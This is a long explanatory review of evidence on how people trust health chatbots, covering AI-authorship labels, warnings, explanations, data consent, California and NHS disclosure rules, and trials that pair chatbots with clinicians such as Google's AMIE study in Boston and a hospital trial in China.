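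In Gallup's survey, 19% of people who had used AI for health said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier. But 11% of recent users said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe. People can't always tell whether a test was unnecessary, and the 11% excludes anyone who received unsafe advice without noticing.

Cost makes skipped visits even harder to interpret. Someone who couldn't have afforded a doctor may say that a chatbot persuaded them not to go, when they would have stayed at home anyway. But a chatbot's firm advice to get urgent care may also persuade someone to find the money.

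To measure harm, researchers would need to follow people's health for months after a skipped visit and compare them with similar people who had not asked a chatbot. They should compare people who could easily have seen a doctor with people who did see one, and people who couldn't afford a visit with others who also went without care. Even a chatbot that is clearly worse than a doctor might leave people who couldn't afford a visit better off.

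## Transparency about sources, limits and data

People who can't afford a doctor or face a long wait for one may use a chatbot without trusting it much. It helps them to know what they are using, when it is likely to be wrong and who will see what they type. The company or clinic behind the chatbot can tell them that it is an AI, warn that it can be wrong, explain how it reached an answer, cite sources, and say who built it and what happens to their data.

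Disclosures about sources, limits and data affect trust in different ways, though people often call them all "transparency" and expect them to raise it. A warning is meant to lower trust, and an explanation can raise trust in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one. It is better to judge disclosures by whether they lead to calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the chatbot is.

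### Saying that the adviser is an AI

People who open ChatGPT know they are using an AI, but people reading a health forum or a message from a clinic may not know whether an AI wrote the text. Labeling AI-written text addresses the worry that a machine is passing for a person. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) tested whether readers can tell without a label.

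Researchers showed 252 UK adults three medical questions each from a Reddit forum, either all about diabetes or all about back pain. Each question came with one reply, either from a medical professional on the forum or from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to answer as a doctor. They deleted any line in which the chatbot said it was not a doctor, since anyone posting its answer on a forum could do the same. Participants then judged whether a person or AI had written each reply.

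On average, participants judged 2.02 of the three replies correctly for back pain and 1.42 for diabetes. Guessing would give 1.5. Half of the participants had the condition or lived with someone who did, and half had practised on examples with notes pointing out signs of AI writing, such as repeated phrases. Neither experience nor training made a clear difference. The gap between back pain and diabetes may be due to the particular replies, since there were only three questions about each.

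Participants often looked for warmth. Commenting on AI replies, 29 people mentioned emotion in the diabetes advice, but only one did for back pain. One participant thought a person had written an AI reply because it "seemed to be responsive to the patient's concerns". Another suggested making an AI reply more human by removing "the vagueness, waffle and arse-covering". Readers who take caution as a sign of AI and warmth as a sign of a person will presumably be even worse at identifying replies from newer chatbots, which write better than GPT-3.5. A label lets readers know whether AI wrote a reply, which they can't reliably tell from the text.

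### Warning that it can be wrong

ChatGPT and Gemini show a short line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with more detailed warnings in an experiment with 500 American adults.

Of the participants, 116 saw only the short line. The other 384 first read cards that each described one risk, gave an example of a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. The researchers randomly varied whether the risks came from a general list or one specific to health. They also varied whether extra cards explained how language models work, for instance that they generate text by probability. Everyone then read the same five ChatGPT conversations, about diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

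The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5 (d = −0.45). Trust was the average of 11 ratings of whether chatbots are competent and honest, and whether people would share information with them and follow their advice. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (d = −0.26). Explaining how the models work may have lowered trust a little further, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

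The researchers expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health, but confidence did not clearly differ with the cards (3.85) and without them (3.97). In their comments, many participants said they would check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. Higher confidence would not necessarily have been an improvement, since among people who saw no cards, those who knew least about language models were the most confident. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's decisions were right.

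Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and a traditional web search for five tasks. The table shows how much the cards changed their preference for the chatbot.

| Task | Effect of the cards (d) |
|---|---|
| Help with daily life with a condition or impairment | −0.30 |
| Medical questions | −0.29 |
| Therapeutic support for mental health | −0.25 |
| Advice on a healthy lifestyle | −0.11 |
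| Company when lonely | −0.07 |

The first two effects are clear, the third is borderline, and the last two could be due to chance. Companionship was the only task for which people preferred the chatbot to a search whether or not they had read the cards.

The cards lowered trust most among people who knew little about language models, bringing their trust closer to that of the well-informed. Only the well-informed became more confident about when to use a chatbot, while people who dislike effortful thinking became less confident. Zhou and colleagues tested at least ten such differences between groups, so one or two of the weaker ones could easily be due to chance. The link between knowledge and confidence has the strongest evidence (p = 0.001), but the study measured knowledge with only two questions.

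Every group without cards saw the line "AI can make mistakes", so the experiment can't show whether that line has any effect by itself. It also can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the bad answers used to illustrate them, since seeing several bad answers in a row might lower anyone's trust. Some participants thought the examples didn't apply to them. One explained why their own experience was different by saying, "I pay $20 a month for Chat GPT".

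### Explaining how it reached an answer

Explanations address the complaint that nobody can see how an AI reaches its conclusions. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) tested their effect on trust before ChatGPT existed. In the study, 750 healthy people in the UK watched a video of about three minutes in which a simulated chatbot asked about symptoms and diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer inflammation of arteries in the head. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four types of explanation.

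| Type of explanation | Reason the chatbot gave for suspecting temporal arteritis |
|---|---|
| Most influential symptoms | Severe pain at the temples and a painful scalp and jaw |
| Similar cases | 8,217 people with these symptoms had received this diagnosis |
| What would have changed the answer | Without the scalp and jaw pain, it would have suggested migraine |
| None | No reason |

The team had looked at ten commercial symptom checkers, which used only the first two types. They expected people to prefer the third, because people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another.

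The type of explanation made no clear difference to trust for migraine (p = 0.65). For temporal arteritis there was a hint of one (p = 0.09), but it disappeared when the researchers looked separately at people's faith in the chatbot and their understanding of what it told them. Giving no explanation did about as well as giving one. Only about 94 people saw each combination of disease and explanation, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

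Woodcock and colleagues conclude that explanations matter little when people already know the disease and more when they don't. The evidence for the second claim is weak. Ratings differed between the two diseases even among people who received no explanation, mainly because they found temporal arteritis harder to understand. Much of the difference may therefore be due to an unfamiliar disease rather than to how the chatbot explained it.

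The explanations did not noticeably affect willingness to use the symptom checker either. Of all participants, 51% would use one instead of searching Google, 44% would use one if they couldn't speak to a clinician, and 9% would never use one.

An explanation that doesn't raise trust can still help someone check an answer. A person who learns that the chatbot would have suggested migraine if they hadn't mentioned jaw pain may remember that they had a tooth out last week, which could explain the pain. The 8,217 earlier cases give them nothing to check, and the chatbot gave the same number for migraine. Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely on AI more without making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This is a particular risk with today's chatbots because a language model can also write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

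### Citing sources

Sources address doubts about accuracy by letting people check an answer without having to trust the chatbot. ChatGPT can now search the web and link to what it finds, which removes one of its earlier weaknesses. But readers still have to open the links and judge whether the pages are reliable. The comparison of answers about rosacea also found that some references don't exist.

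None of the experiments in this section compared answers with and without sources, so they don't show whether citations make people trust health chatbots more or help them judge which answers to trust. Sources would probably help most with general questions that a health service's website can answer, such as what a drug is for. When someone asks about their own symptoms, the answer may be wrong for them even if a genuine source supports every sentence.

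### Who built it and what happens to the data

People can also doubt the motives of the company behind a chatbot. In the forum experiment, 90.5% of participants agreed that an AI giving them health advice should declare who had developed it. Fewer than half (47.2%) would be comfortable receiving health advice from an AI, and about 36% would not.

Shulman and colleagues found only weak relationships between wanting transparency and trusting AI advice, though they describe a strong one. People who thought it helpful to know whether a private company, an AI system or other forum members had reviewed the advice trusted AI slightly more (r = 0.17). People who wanted to know the developer trusted it slightly less (r = −0.19). Each explains less than 4% of the variation in trust. The researchers didn't test how learning the developer's name affects trust, and it could reassure or worry people depending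 on the company.

Developers publish some of this information in model cards, standard documents that describe how a model works and its limits, but few patients would look there. In a study that Zhou and colleagues cite, only 17.4% of the model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had a completed section on bias, risks and limitations.

Telling people how their data will be used falls short of asking their permission. *Listening to Patients’ Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care* (Chandrasekaran, Takale and Moustakas, 2025) analysed answers from 6,904 people in Canada to an online survey from late 2023. Of these, 64.7% were comfortable with scientists using their personal health data for AI research after they had given informed consent, but only 47.4% were comfortable with researchers using it without explicit consent, even with identifying details removed.

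The 17-point gap probably understates how much consent matters, because the second use also involved removing names. That should have made people more comfortable with it, as it did when King's College London asked about NHS records. Many of the Canadians apparently cared about being asked as well as about remaining anonymous.

The paper's abstract also overstates the effect of consent by describing a rise from 44.6% to 64.7%. The 44.6% includes only people who were "moderately" comfortable with AI in healthcare, not those who were "very" comfortable. Since 42.4% were uncomfortable and the scale had no neutral option, about 58% were comfortable, so the real difference was about 7 points. Both questions about data were about research by scientists. People may be less willing to share data with a company that wants to improve its product, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not ask about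 that.

### Teaching people which questions to ask

A general warning about chatbots doesn't help people decide what to do with a particular question. The Sydney team that surveyed Australians' use of ChatGPT for health tried teaching people to tell higher-risk questions from lower-risk ones. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 592 adults in the analysis, all of whom had used ChatGPT in the past six months and none of whom had a university education.

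The researchers designed the material with six members of the public. One group watched an animation lasting 3 minutes 40 seconds, another looked at seven images in the style of an Instagram post, and a control group saw a government poster on healthy eating. Everyone then rated seven possible questions from 1 (definitely avoid asking ChatGPT) to 5 (definitely try).

| What people might ask ChatGPT | Animation | Images | Control |
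|---|---|---|---|
| *Lower risk* | | | |
| About a health condition | 4.23 | 4.11 | 4.06 |
| About treatments for a condition | 3.94 | 4.03 | 4.08 |
| What a blood test measures | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| To simplify reputable information | 3.63 | 3.53 | 3.60 |
| **Average** | **3.94** | **3.90** | **3.89** |
| *Higher risk* | | | |
| Whether someone should have a specific treatment | 2.24 | 2.50 | 2.98 |
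| What a blood test result means | 2.62 | 2.80 | 3.26 |
| Whether symptoms need a doctor | 2.39 | 2.76 | 3.13 |
| **Average** | **2.42** | **2.69** | **3.12** |

The animation reduced people's willingness to ask the higher-risk questions by about 0.7 standard deviations, and the images reduced it by about 0.4. Neither changed their willingness to ask the other questions. The effect didn't clearly depend on health literacy, the ability to find and understand health information, although only about 100 participants had limited health literacy.

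General trust in ChatGPT also fell, to 2.58 with the animation and 2.84 with the images, compared with 3.17 in the control group. People remained just as willing to ask what gout is, but became more reluctant to ask whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for it. A researcher who measured only trust would have missed this more useful change and concluded that the material had simply put people off.

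The trial comes closer than the others to showing better calibration, but its design favored that result. The images gave examples of questions to try and to avoid, and participants answered similar questions a few minutes later. The scenarios were new, so participants had to apply what they had learned, but they could also have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Ayre and colleagues did not check what people later asked ChatGPT.

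The lesson's usefulness also depends on the accuracy of its list. Earlier accuracy tests found that chatbots are worse at deciding what to do about symptoms than at giving general information, which supports the team's division. But a newer chatbot might become good at interpreting blood tests, and the material would then steer people away from useful help. Avoiding a risky question is an improvement only if people have somewhere better to take it.

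### Approval, notice and the right to refuse

Most people have no way to test a chatbot themselves, and many would like an official body to do it. In the poll by King's College London, 76% wanted AI tools to be officially approved before doctors use them, while 17% would let doctors choose freely. Even among NHS workers, only 27% preferred to leave the choice to doctors.

Approval could make people less watchful. In research cited by Zhou and colleagues, certification had this effect and raised people's trust in an AI system before they used it. This is a risk if an approved tool isn't reliable for everything, because someone might take approval for one task, such as booking appointments, as approval for another.

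For each of four uses of AI in patient care, a majority of those polled also wanted the NHS to tell patients in advance and let them opt out.

| Use of AI in the NHS | Tell patients and let them opt out | Tell patients, with no opt-out | No need to tell patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting diagnoses from test results | 63% | 16% | 16% |
| Writing a summary of an appointment | 59% | 18% | 18% |
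| Flagging concerns in X-rays and other images | 58% | 18% | 19% |
| Deciding how urgently a patient needs treatment | 58% | 17% | 18% |

The percentages hardly vary between uses, although writing up an appointment seems much less risky than deciding who gets treatment first. People may have been expressing a general principle rather than weighing each use. They also weren't asked to consider any downside, such as a longer wait for patients who refuse AI.

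NHS rules give patients less than this. For most tools used in direct care, patients must be able to find clear information on whether AI processes their personal data, but a privacy notice on a website is enough. Clinicians must make sure patients know when AI software is recording a consultation. Patients have no right to opt out of AI in their direct care, though they can keep their confidential information out of research and planning. King's College London cites a finding by the Patients Association, a charity, that only 10% of patients say they were clearly informed when AI was used in their care.

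California requires more direct notice. Under the legal text in AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*, clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health must say that AI generated them and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of a phone message. The law has been in force since 1 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services Bill (AB 3030)*.

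The law has a large exception. Patients don't have to be told that AI wrote a message if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed it. This makes sense if the notice is mainly a warning that nobody has checked the message, but it won't satisfy people who want to know whenever AI is used. Messages about appointments and bills don't need a notice either.

From 1 January 2026, a second Californian law prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed medical professionals, for instance by using misleading titles or letters after a name, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law, Targeting AI Misrepresentation in Health Care*. The forum experiment, in which GPT-3.5 replied in the role of a doctor and had its disclaimers removed, shows how easily such replies could mislead a reader even without a title.

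Two California laws protect health data in apps and chatbots, but neither gives much protection to someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash at home. The first already holds health apps designed to store medical information for patients or clinicians to the confidentiality standards of a health care provider (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The second, signed on 30 September 2026, extends these standards to "health care chatbots", which GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) defines as generative AI systems that converse in a human-like way, use people's health information to support health services, and are *marketed* for that purpose. Companies that offer them will generally not be allowed to sell medical information or use it for marketing. The second law will probably take effect in January 2027, like most Californian laws signed this year.

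The condition about marketing matters because most people who ask AI about their health use a general-purpose chatbot. A product sold as a health assistant would probably fall under the new law, while the same company's general-purpose chatbot might not, even if a user typed the same symptoms into both. Someone worried about privacy would have to know which kind they were using.

### Whether disclosure puts people off good advice

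A serious objection to disclosure is that it makes people distrust good advice along with bad. In the source-label experiments, people rated identical text lower when they thought AI had written it. Zhou's cards lowered trust in chatbots' competence, honesty and other qualities, and one participant concluded that "AI can not be trusted". Someone who loses trust in chatbots and has no doctor to ask could end up without any advice.

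How much good advice people lose depends on what the warning covers. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot answered 100 questions, 80 of them well. If a general warning made someone ignore half of its answers at random, they would lose 40 good answers and avoid 10 bad ones, or four good answers lost for every bad one avoided. If the warning covered only the 40 questions on whether a symptom needs a doctor, and they ignored all those answers, they would lose 23 good answers and avoid 17 bad ones, or about 1.4 good answers for every bad one.

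This is a reason to make warnings more specific, not to leave them out. Hiding that AI wrote a message would keep trust higher, but readers would lose a clue to its reliability that they can't get from the writing. The Australian trial suggests that specific advice can make people more careful with risky questions without putting them off the rest. A chatbot could similarly show a stronger warning only when someone asks about treatment or symptoms. Neither the Australian nor the American experiment tested this during a real conversation, though, and both measured the effect straight after people had seen the material once. People may stop noticing a warning they see every day.

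A warning should also tell people what to do instead. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they explained how to respond to the danger. Telling people to see a doctor is little help if they turned to the chatbot because they couldn't get an appointment, but giving them the number of a free nurse helpline might help.

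## Chatbots combined with clinicians

Labels and warnings leave people to find a clinician on their own, whereas a hybrid pathway combines the chatbot with a clinician from the start. This should reassure people who doubt a chatbot's accuracy, want someone to be responsible or would rather see a person. Whether it does depends largely on what they compare it with, since people tend to like the combination more than AI alone but less than a clinician alone.

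### Four ways to divide the work

The main ways of combining chatbots with clinicians differ in when the clinician gets involved and how much the chatbot has already told the patient by then. The table shows who would normally be responsible for the advice, though the law varies between countries.

| Pathway | What the patient sees | What the clinician sees | Who answers for the advice | Reservation it addresses |
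|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot takes the history before a visit | Questions, and sometimes possible diagnoses | A transcript or summary | The clinician at the visit | Wanting to see a person |
| Clinician approves the chatbot's advice | Advice that a clinician has approved | The conversation and the draft advice | The clinician who approves it | Fear of wrong answers |
| Chatbot handles minor problems and passes on the rest | Advice from the chatbot or a clinician | Only the cases it passes on | The service for minor problems, the clinician for the rest | Not trusting a chatbot with anything serious |
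| Clinician uses a chatbot in the consultation | A clinician, and perhaps the screen | The chatbot's answers | The clinician | Fear that a machine will overlook what is unusual about them |

When a chatbot takes the medical history, the patient answers its questions at home or in the waiting room. The chatbot follows up on anything unclear and writes a summary, which the doctor reads before the visit. During the visit, the doctor checks the main points with the patient, who can correct any mistakes. The doctor then examines the patient and decides what to do.

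A chatbot can take a patient's history and send its suggested diagnosis and treatment to a clinician instead of the patient. The clinician can then approve the draft, change it or ask to see the patient. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of this arrangement with AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. In simulated consultations, AMIE did better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors at giving a supervising doctor a history, possible diagnoses and a plan.

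The company Alan Health requires a doctor to rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. If patients can read a reply before the doctor rates it, some may already have acted on it by then. Staff monitor all replies from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact patients if a reply is inappropriate or there is an immediate safety concern.

A chatbot that handles minor problems itself first has to decide which ones are minor. A mistake at this step is harder to catch than in the other pathways, because a patient it wrongly reassures never reaches a clinician. Hippocratic AI, a company whose chatbots hand patients over to nurses, limits this risk by giving the chatbots only low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis. King's College London found that only 16% of British adults would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional's review, even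 if this significantly reduced waiting times.

In the last pathway, the doctor asks a chatbot questions during the consultation and decides what to do with the answers. British patients think this is much more common than it is. When King's College London asked people to guess what share of GPs use AI for clinical decisions, the median guess was 39%, but a 2025 survey of GPs found that 8% did.

### Whether people would let a chatbot take their history

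Most Germans say they could accept a chatbot that takes their medical history. *Acceptance of Medical History-Taking Supported by Artificial Intelligence and Chatbots* (Haug, Currle and Weber, 2026) surveyed about 1,000 adults aged 18 to 74 in November 2024 and another 1,000 a year later. In 2024, about two-thirds could imagine "well" or "very well" using such a chatbot in a doctor's surgery, and 59% could imagine using one at home before an appointment. The figures were almost the same in 2025, at 64% and 59%.

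The small gap between the surgery and the home may have a practical cause. Haug and colleagues point out that people at home need their own device and have no staff to ask. In both settings, the patient still sees a doctor afterwards.

Support is far higher in Germany than in Britain, where 24% of adults would be comfortable with a GP using a chatbot in a consultation. The questions differ, and it is easier to imagine using a chatbot than to feel comfortable with it, but the chatbot's task probably matters too. A chatbot that takes a medical history only collects information, and members of the British diabetes community were also more comfortable with a chatbot collecting information than giving advice.

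The strongest predictor of willingness in the German survey was whether people expected the chatbot to be practical. On average, respondents were worried about data protection and data security, but worry about data protection did not clearly predict willingness in 2025 once the researchers accounted for other factors. About 75% even wanted the history stored in their electronic health record.

Most respondents were imagining the experience. In 2025, 39% had entered their own medical history on a device at a doctor's surgery, and about a fifth of those, or roughly 8% of the sample, said AI had been involved. The survey also left out people aged 75 and over, who tend to need the most care and have the most trouble with new devices.

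Support is much weaker when AI helps to make the diagnosis. In *Expectations and concerns of primary healthcare patients in rural areas*, a survey of patients in rural areas and small towns in Poland, only 5.9% would fully trust an AI diagnosis even with a doctor involved, and 40.7% were unsure. Full trust is a high bar for any diagnosis, but the large unsure group suggests that a doctor's involvement does not remove many people's doubts.

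### Google's trial in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. The patients had booked an urgent appointment about a single problem, and clinic staff had decided that none of them needed emergency care. The team excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint.

Up to five days before the appointment, each patient had a text conversation with AMIE on a computer. AMIE asked about the problem, summarised the answers so that the patient could correct any errors, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A second doctor watched the whole conversation through screen sharing and could stop it, then talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The doctor at the appointment received the transcript and a summary.

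Of the 100 patients who completed the conversation, 98 went on to their appointment. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for any of the reasons set in advance, such as emotional distress or potential harm. Brodeur and colleagues describe three conversations in which a supervisor added or corrected something. In one, AMIE had told a patient that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six such conversations.

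It is encouraging that none of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, but 100 is too few to rule out rare dangers. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97^100). At that rate, a clinic that used the chatbot for thousands of patients a year could have dozens of dangerous conversations.

Patients completed a questionnaire about their general attitudes to AI before the conversation, after it and after the appointment. Their scores improved after the conversation (p < 0.001) and stayed at about the same level after the appointment. Scores improved on both parts of the questionnaire, so patients saw AI as more useful and were less worried about it. In interviews with 20 patients, many said they had been sceptical at first but came to think AMIE did a good job.

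The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value does not show how large it was. It also can't be attributed to the chatbot alone, because patients filled in the second questionnaire after the supervising doctor had talked to them and corrected any errors. Some may have been rating the whole service, including the doctor's answers to their questions. Most patients rated the conversation favourably, but they were more often neutral about whether AMIE was honest and trustworthy and whether it would keep their information confidential.

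The patients were also a select group. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, more than half of them by people over 60, while about half of the participants were under 50. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, and the researchers paid them $25, later $50. People who volunteer for such a study may be easier to persuade than those who decline.

AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but its first suggestion was right in only 56%. A patient who read the list at home would therefore often have seen the right diagnosis without knowing which one it was. The appointment helps most with identifying it, since the doctor could examine the patient and order tests.

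Doctors who read the material found it helpful in 75% of 44 visits, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, the ten doctors with the most patients in the study said they could spend less of the visit gathering facts and more giving advice.

Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), takes its title from this part of the results. The interviews support that claim, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same patients would have got on just as well with their doctors without AMIE. Google's parent company also funded the study.

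### When only the patient sees the chatbot

A much larger trial in China, which had a comparison group, found a less favorable result. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients at a large public hospital a chatbot to use before their appointments. The trial covered more than 10,000 visits over a month. Patients could describe their symptoms and get personal advice, but the doctors received no summary and did not know about the experiment.

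Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it. The researchers then surveyed some of the patients and 171 doctors.

| Survey answer | Chatbot offered | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| *Patients* | | |
| Very satisfied with the visit | 83.3% | about 86% |
| Intend to follow the doctor's advice fully | 84.5% | 90% |
| *Doctors* | | |
| Patients describe their symptoms very clearly | 24.8% | 19.4% |
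| Communication with patients is very smooth | 36.7% | 30.6% |

Doctors thought communication was better, while patients thought it was slightly worse. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that patients may have expected more of the visit after reading about their problem. A doctor with a few minutes per patient may find an organised patient easier to deal with and still leave several of that patient's questions unanswered.

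The difference in satisfaction in the survey could be due to chance. The 5.5-point drop in intention to follow advice is harder to dismiss as chance, but it seems too large to come only from the 17% who used the chatbot, since their intention would have to have fallen by about 32 points (5.5/0.17). Users were probably more likely than others to answer the survey. Hospital records showed no clear difference in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests that their doctors ordered.

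The chatbot changed what doctors ordered. It usually attached warnings to medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests with almost no caveats. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. The researchers attribute this pattern to developers' fear of legal liability, since recommending a drug is riskier for a company than recommending a test. Some of the prescriptions patients didn't receive were probably unnecessary, because Chinese hospitals have long overprescribed antibiotics and traditional medicine.

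Patients therefore came to appointments with advice that the doctor had not seen and might disagree with. In Britain, most people want a second doctor to review the case when an approved AI system and their own doctor disagree, but few hospitals could offer that every time a patient had consulted a chatbot. A doctor who had the transcript could at least explain why they were ignoring the chatbot's advice.

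Whether a chatbot is part of a hospital's service may also matter. The Chinese team cites two other trials of chatbots used this way. One chatbot helped nurses at reception, and the other took patients' histories and suggested diagnoses and tests before they saw a specialist. Patient satisfaction improved in both trials.

Feeling prepared is also different from having a better visit. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots in Google's health app. When asked right after the conversation, before seeing a doctor, those who used either of the two chatbots designed for visit preparation were more likely to say they felt prepared than those who used the plain one. In the Chinese trial, 84% of the users who answered the survey rated the chatbot very helpful, but patients offered it were no happier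 with their visits.

### Doctors who use AI

The strongest evidence against hybrid pathways comes from an American experiment, *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*. In June 2024, Chen and Cui (2025) asked 1,762 adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", who had average experience and expertise. Participants were randomly assigned different descriptions of the doctor's use of AI "such as ChatGPT" to evaluate symptoms and choose treatments. The table shows how inclined they were to seek this doctor's help, on a scale from 0 to 1.

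| What participants read | Average intention to seek help |
|---|---|
| The doctor does not use AI at all | 0.63 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.50 |
| The doctor uses AI to a moderate extent | 0.34 |
| The doctor uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

Participants who read that the doctor used AI also trusted the doctor less, as a person and as a professional. Age, sex, education and political party made little difference. Moderate use put people off almost as much as extensive use, so a promise to use AI sparingly would probably not help much.

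The main analysis by Chen and Cui makes the effect look somewhat larger than it would be in comparison with an ordinary doctor, because it compares the two groups that read about AI use with the other two combined, one of which had read that the doctor avoided AI completely. That gap is about 0.25, or one full step on the original five-point scale. The doctor who used AI scored about 0.18 lower than a doctor participants had read nothing about, which is still a clear drop.

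If Americans overestimate doctors' use of AI as much as the British do, some participants may have assumed that an ordinary doctor used it, which could help explain the rise from 0.50 to 0.63 for a doctor who avoids AI. Others may have taken the sentence about avoiding AI as a sign of a careful doctor, since they had almost nothing else to judge by.

The wording probably made participants' reactions more negative. They read nothing about why the doctor used AI or whether it improved the diagnosis, and the only example was a general-purpose chatbot that they could use at home. Chen and Cui suggest that people may question the judgement of a doctor who relies on such a tool. They cite an earlier study in which 94% of patients would accept AI assistance in skin cancer screening, while 41% would accept AI alone. But many of the 94% might still have preferred a doctor who worked without AI.

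These results fit the earlier finding that people find an AI diagnosis much more attractive when a clinician is involved. Adding a doctor improves on a chatbot alone, but people who start with a doctor may feel that adding a chatbot gives them less of the doctor. Miles and colleagues found the same order for severe conditions, with a GP alone first, a GP with a chatbot second, and a chatbot alone last. A hybrid service should therefore appeal more to people who would otherwise use ChatGPT alone than to people who already have a doctor they like.

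People may dislike this use of chatbots less after experiencing it. In the British survey, 54% of people who had seen a clinician use a chatbot in a consultation were comfortable with it, compared with 24% of those who had to imagine it. The shares who were uncomfortable were 28% and 55%. The first group had only 171 people, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Self-selection could explain why patients who have seen a chatbot used in a consultation are more comfortable with the idea, but only if it was strong. If seeing a chatbot in use changed nobody's mind, about 16% of the people who are comfortable with the idea would have seen one used, compared with 5% of everyone else. Patients who like AI would then have to be three times as likely to have had such a consultation, or to remember it. That is possible, but experience probably explains some of the gap.

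Chen and Cui likewise found that frequent users of AI were less put off by Doctor M's use of it. But familiarity with AI doesn't remove the wish for a human. The hip patients in Berlin still preferred a doctor's information even after a doctor read them ChatGPT's answers. In Britain, 49% of adults, and 58% of women, expect AI to damage patients' personal relationships with their healthcare providers over the next ten years.

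### Patients who don't tell their doctor

Many people combine chatbots and clinicians on their own by asking a chatbot before seeing a doctor. The doctor can correct the chatbot's mistakes only if the patient mentions what it said. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,044 Polish adults in March and April 2026, of whom 519 had used AI before a medical visit. Of those 519, 82.5% said they had not told the doctor and 11.9% said they had.

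Of those who said no, 88% gave fear of a negative reaction from the doctor as a reason, and 73% did not want to undermine the doctor's authority. Only 29% thought it unimportant to mention. These patients seem to have kept quiet mainly to protect the relationship, so telling them that chatbots make mistakes would probably not change their behaviour. Doctors might change it by asking about AI as routinely as they ask about vitamins, since 30% said the doctor hadn't asked.

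The 82.5% is an unreliable estimate of how many patients hide their AI use. Wójcik and colleagues did not check that the visit took place, and 28% of the 519 had at some time given up a visit because AI suggested they didn't need one. However, the share who answered no was almost the same (83%) among those who said they had never given up a visit for this reason. The researchers also recruited mainly through Instagram and could not rule out repeated or automated answers.

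In the Chinese trial, by contrast, 80.6% of the surveyed users in the chatbot group said they had told their doctor. The two surveys reached very different people, but one likely reason for the gap is that the Chinese patients got their chatbot through the hospital, so mentioning it was less likely to look like a challenge to the doctor. A service that sends the doctor a transcript avoids the problem, because the patient doesn't have to bring up the chatbot.

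### Whether the clinician checks, and how long it takes

A transcript helps only if someone reads it, and doctors in the Boston trial did not always get the chance. They completed surveys for 60 visits and said in 16 of them that they had not had a chance to review the conversation. No survey was completed for the other 38 visits, so doctors confirmed reading the material in fewer than half of the 98 visits. Part of the problem was technical, because staff had to email the transcripts. Patients who had spent time describing their symptoms may still have been annoyed to start again.

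When a clinician's approval is the main safeguard, failing to check the chatbot's advice matters more. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot drafts advice for 100 patients and 10 of the drafts are bad. A doctor who spends five minutes on each draft corrects 8 of the bad ones, while a doctor who spends one minute on each corrects 2.

| How the doctor checks the drafts | Doctor's time | Bad advice that reaches patients | Chance that a patient's advice is good |
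|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None | 10 | 90% |
| One minute each | 100 minutes | 8 | 92% |
| Five minutes each | 500 minutes | 2 | 98% |

Patients would see the same words, "approved by a doctor", in the last two rows, even though the quick check adds very little. They might also trust the advice more than a chatbot's, and so be less likely to question it. This matters more under California's notice rules, which don't require a label saying that AI wrote a message if a professional has read and reviewed it.

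There is little direct evidence on how often clinicians approve a chatbot's advice to patients without reading it properly, but the supervising doctors in Boston warned that clinicians might rely on AMIE too much or fixate on its suggested diagnoses. A good chatbot may make this more likely, since a clinician who has read fifty sound drafts in a row will probably read the next one less closely. Services could test their reviewers by occasionally inserting a draft with a deliberate mistake, as long as it can't reach a patient.

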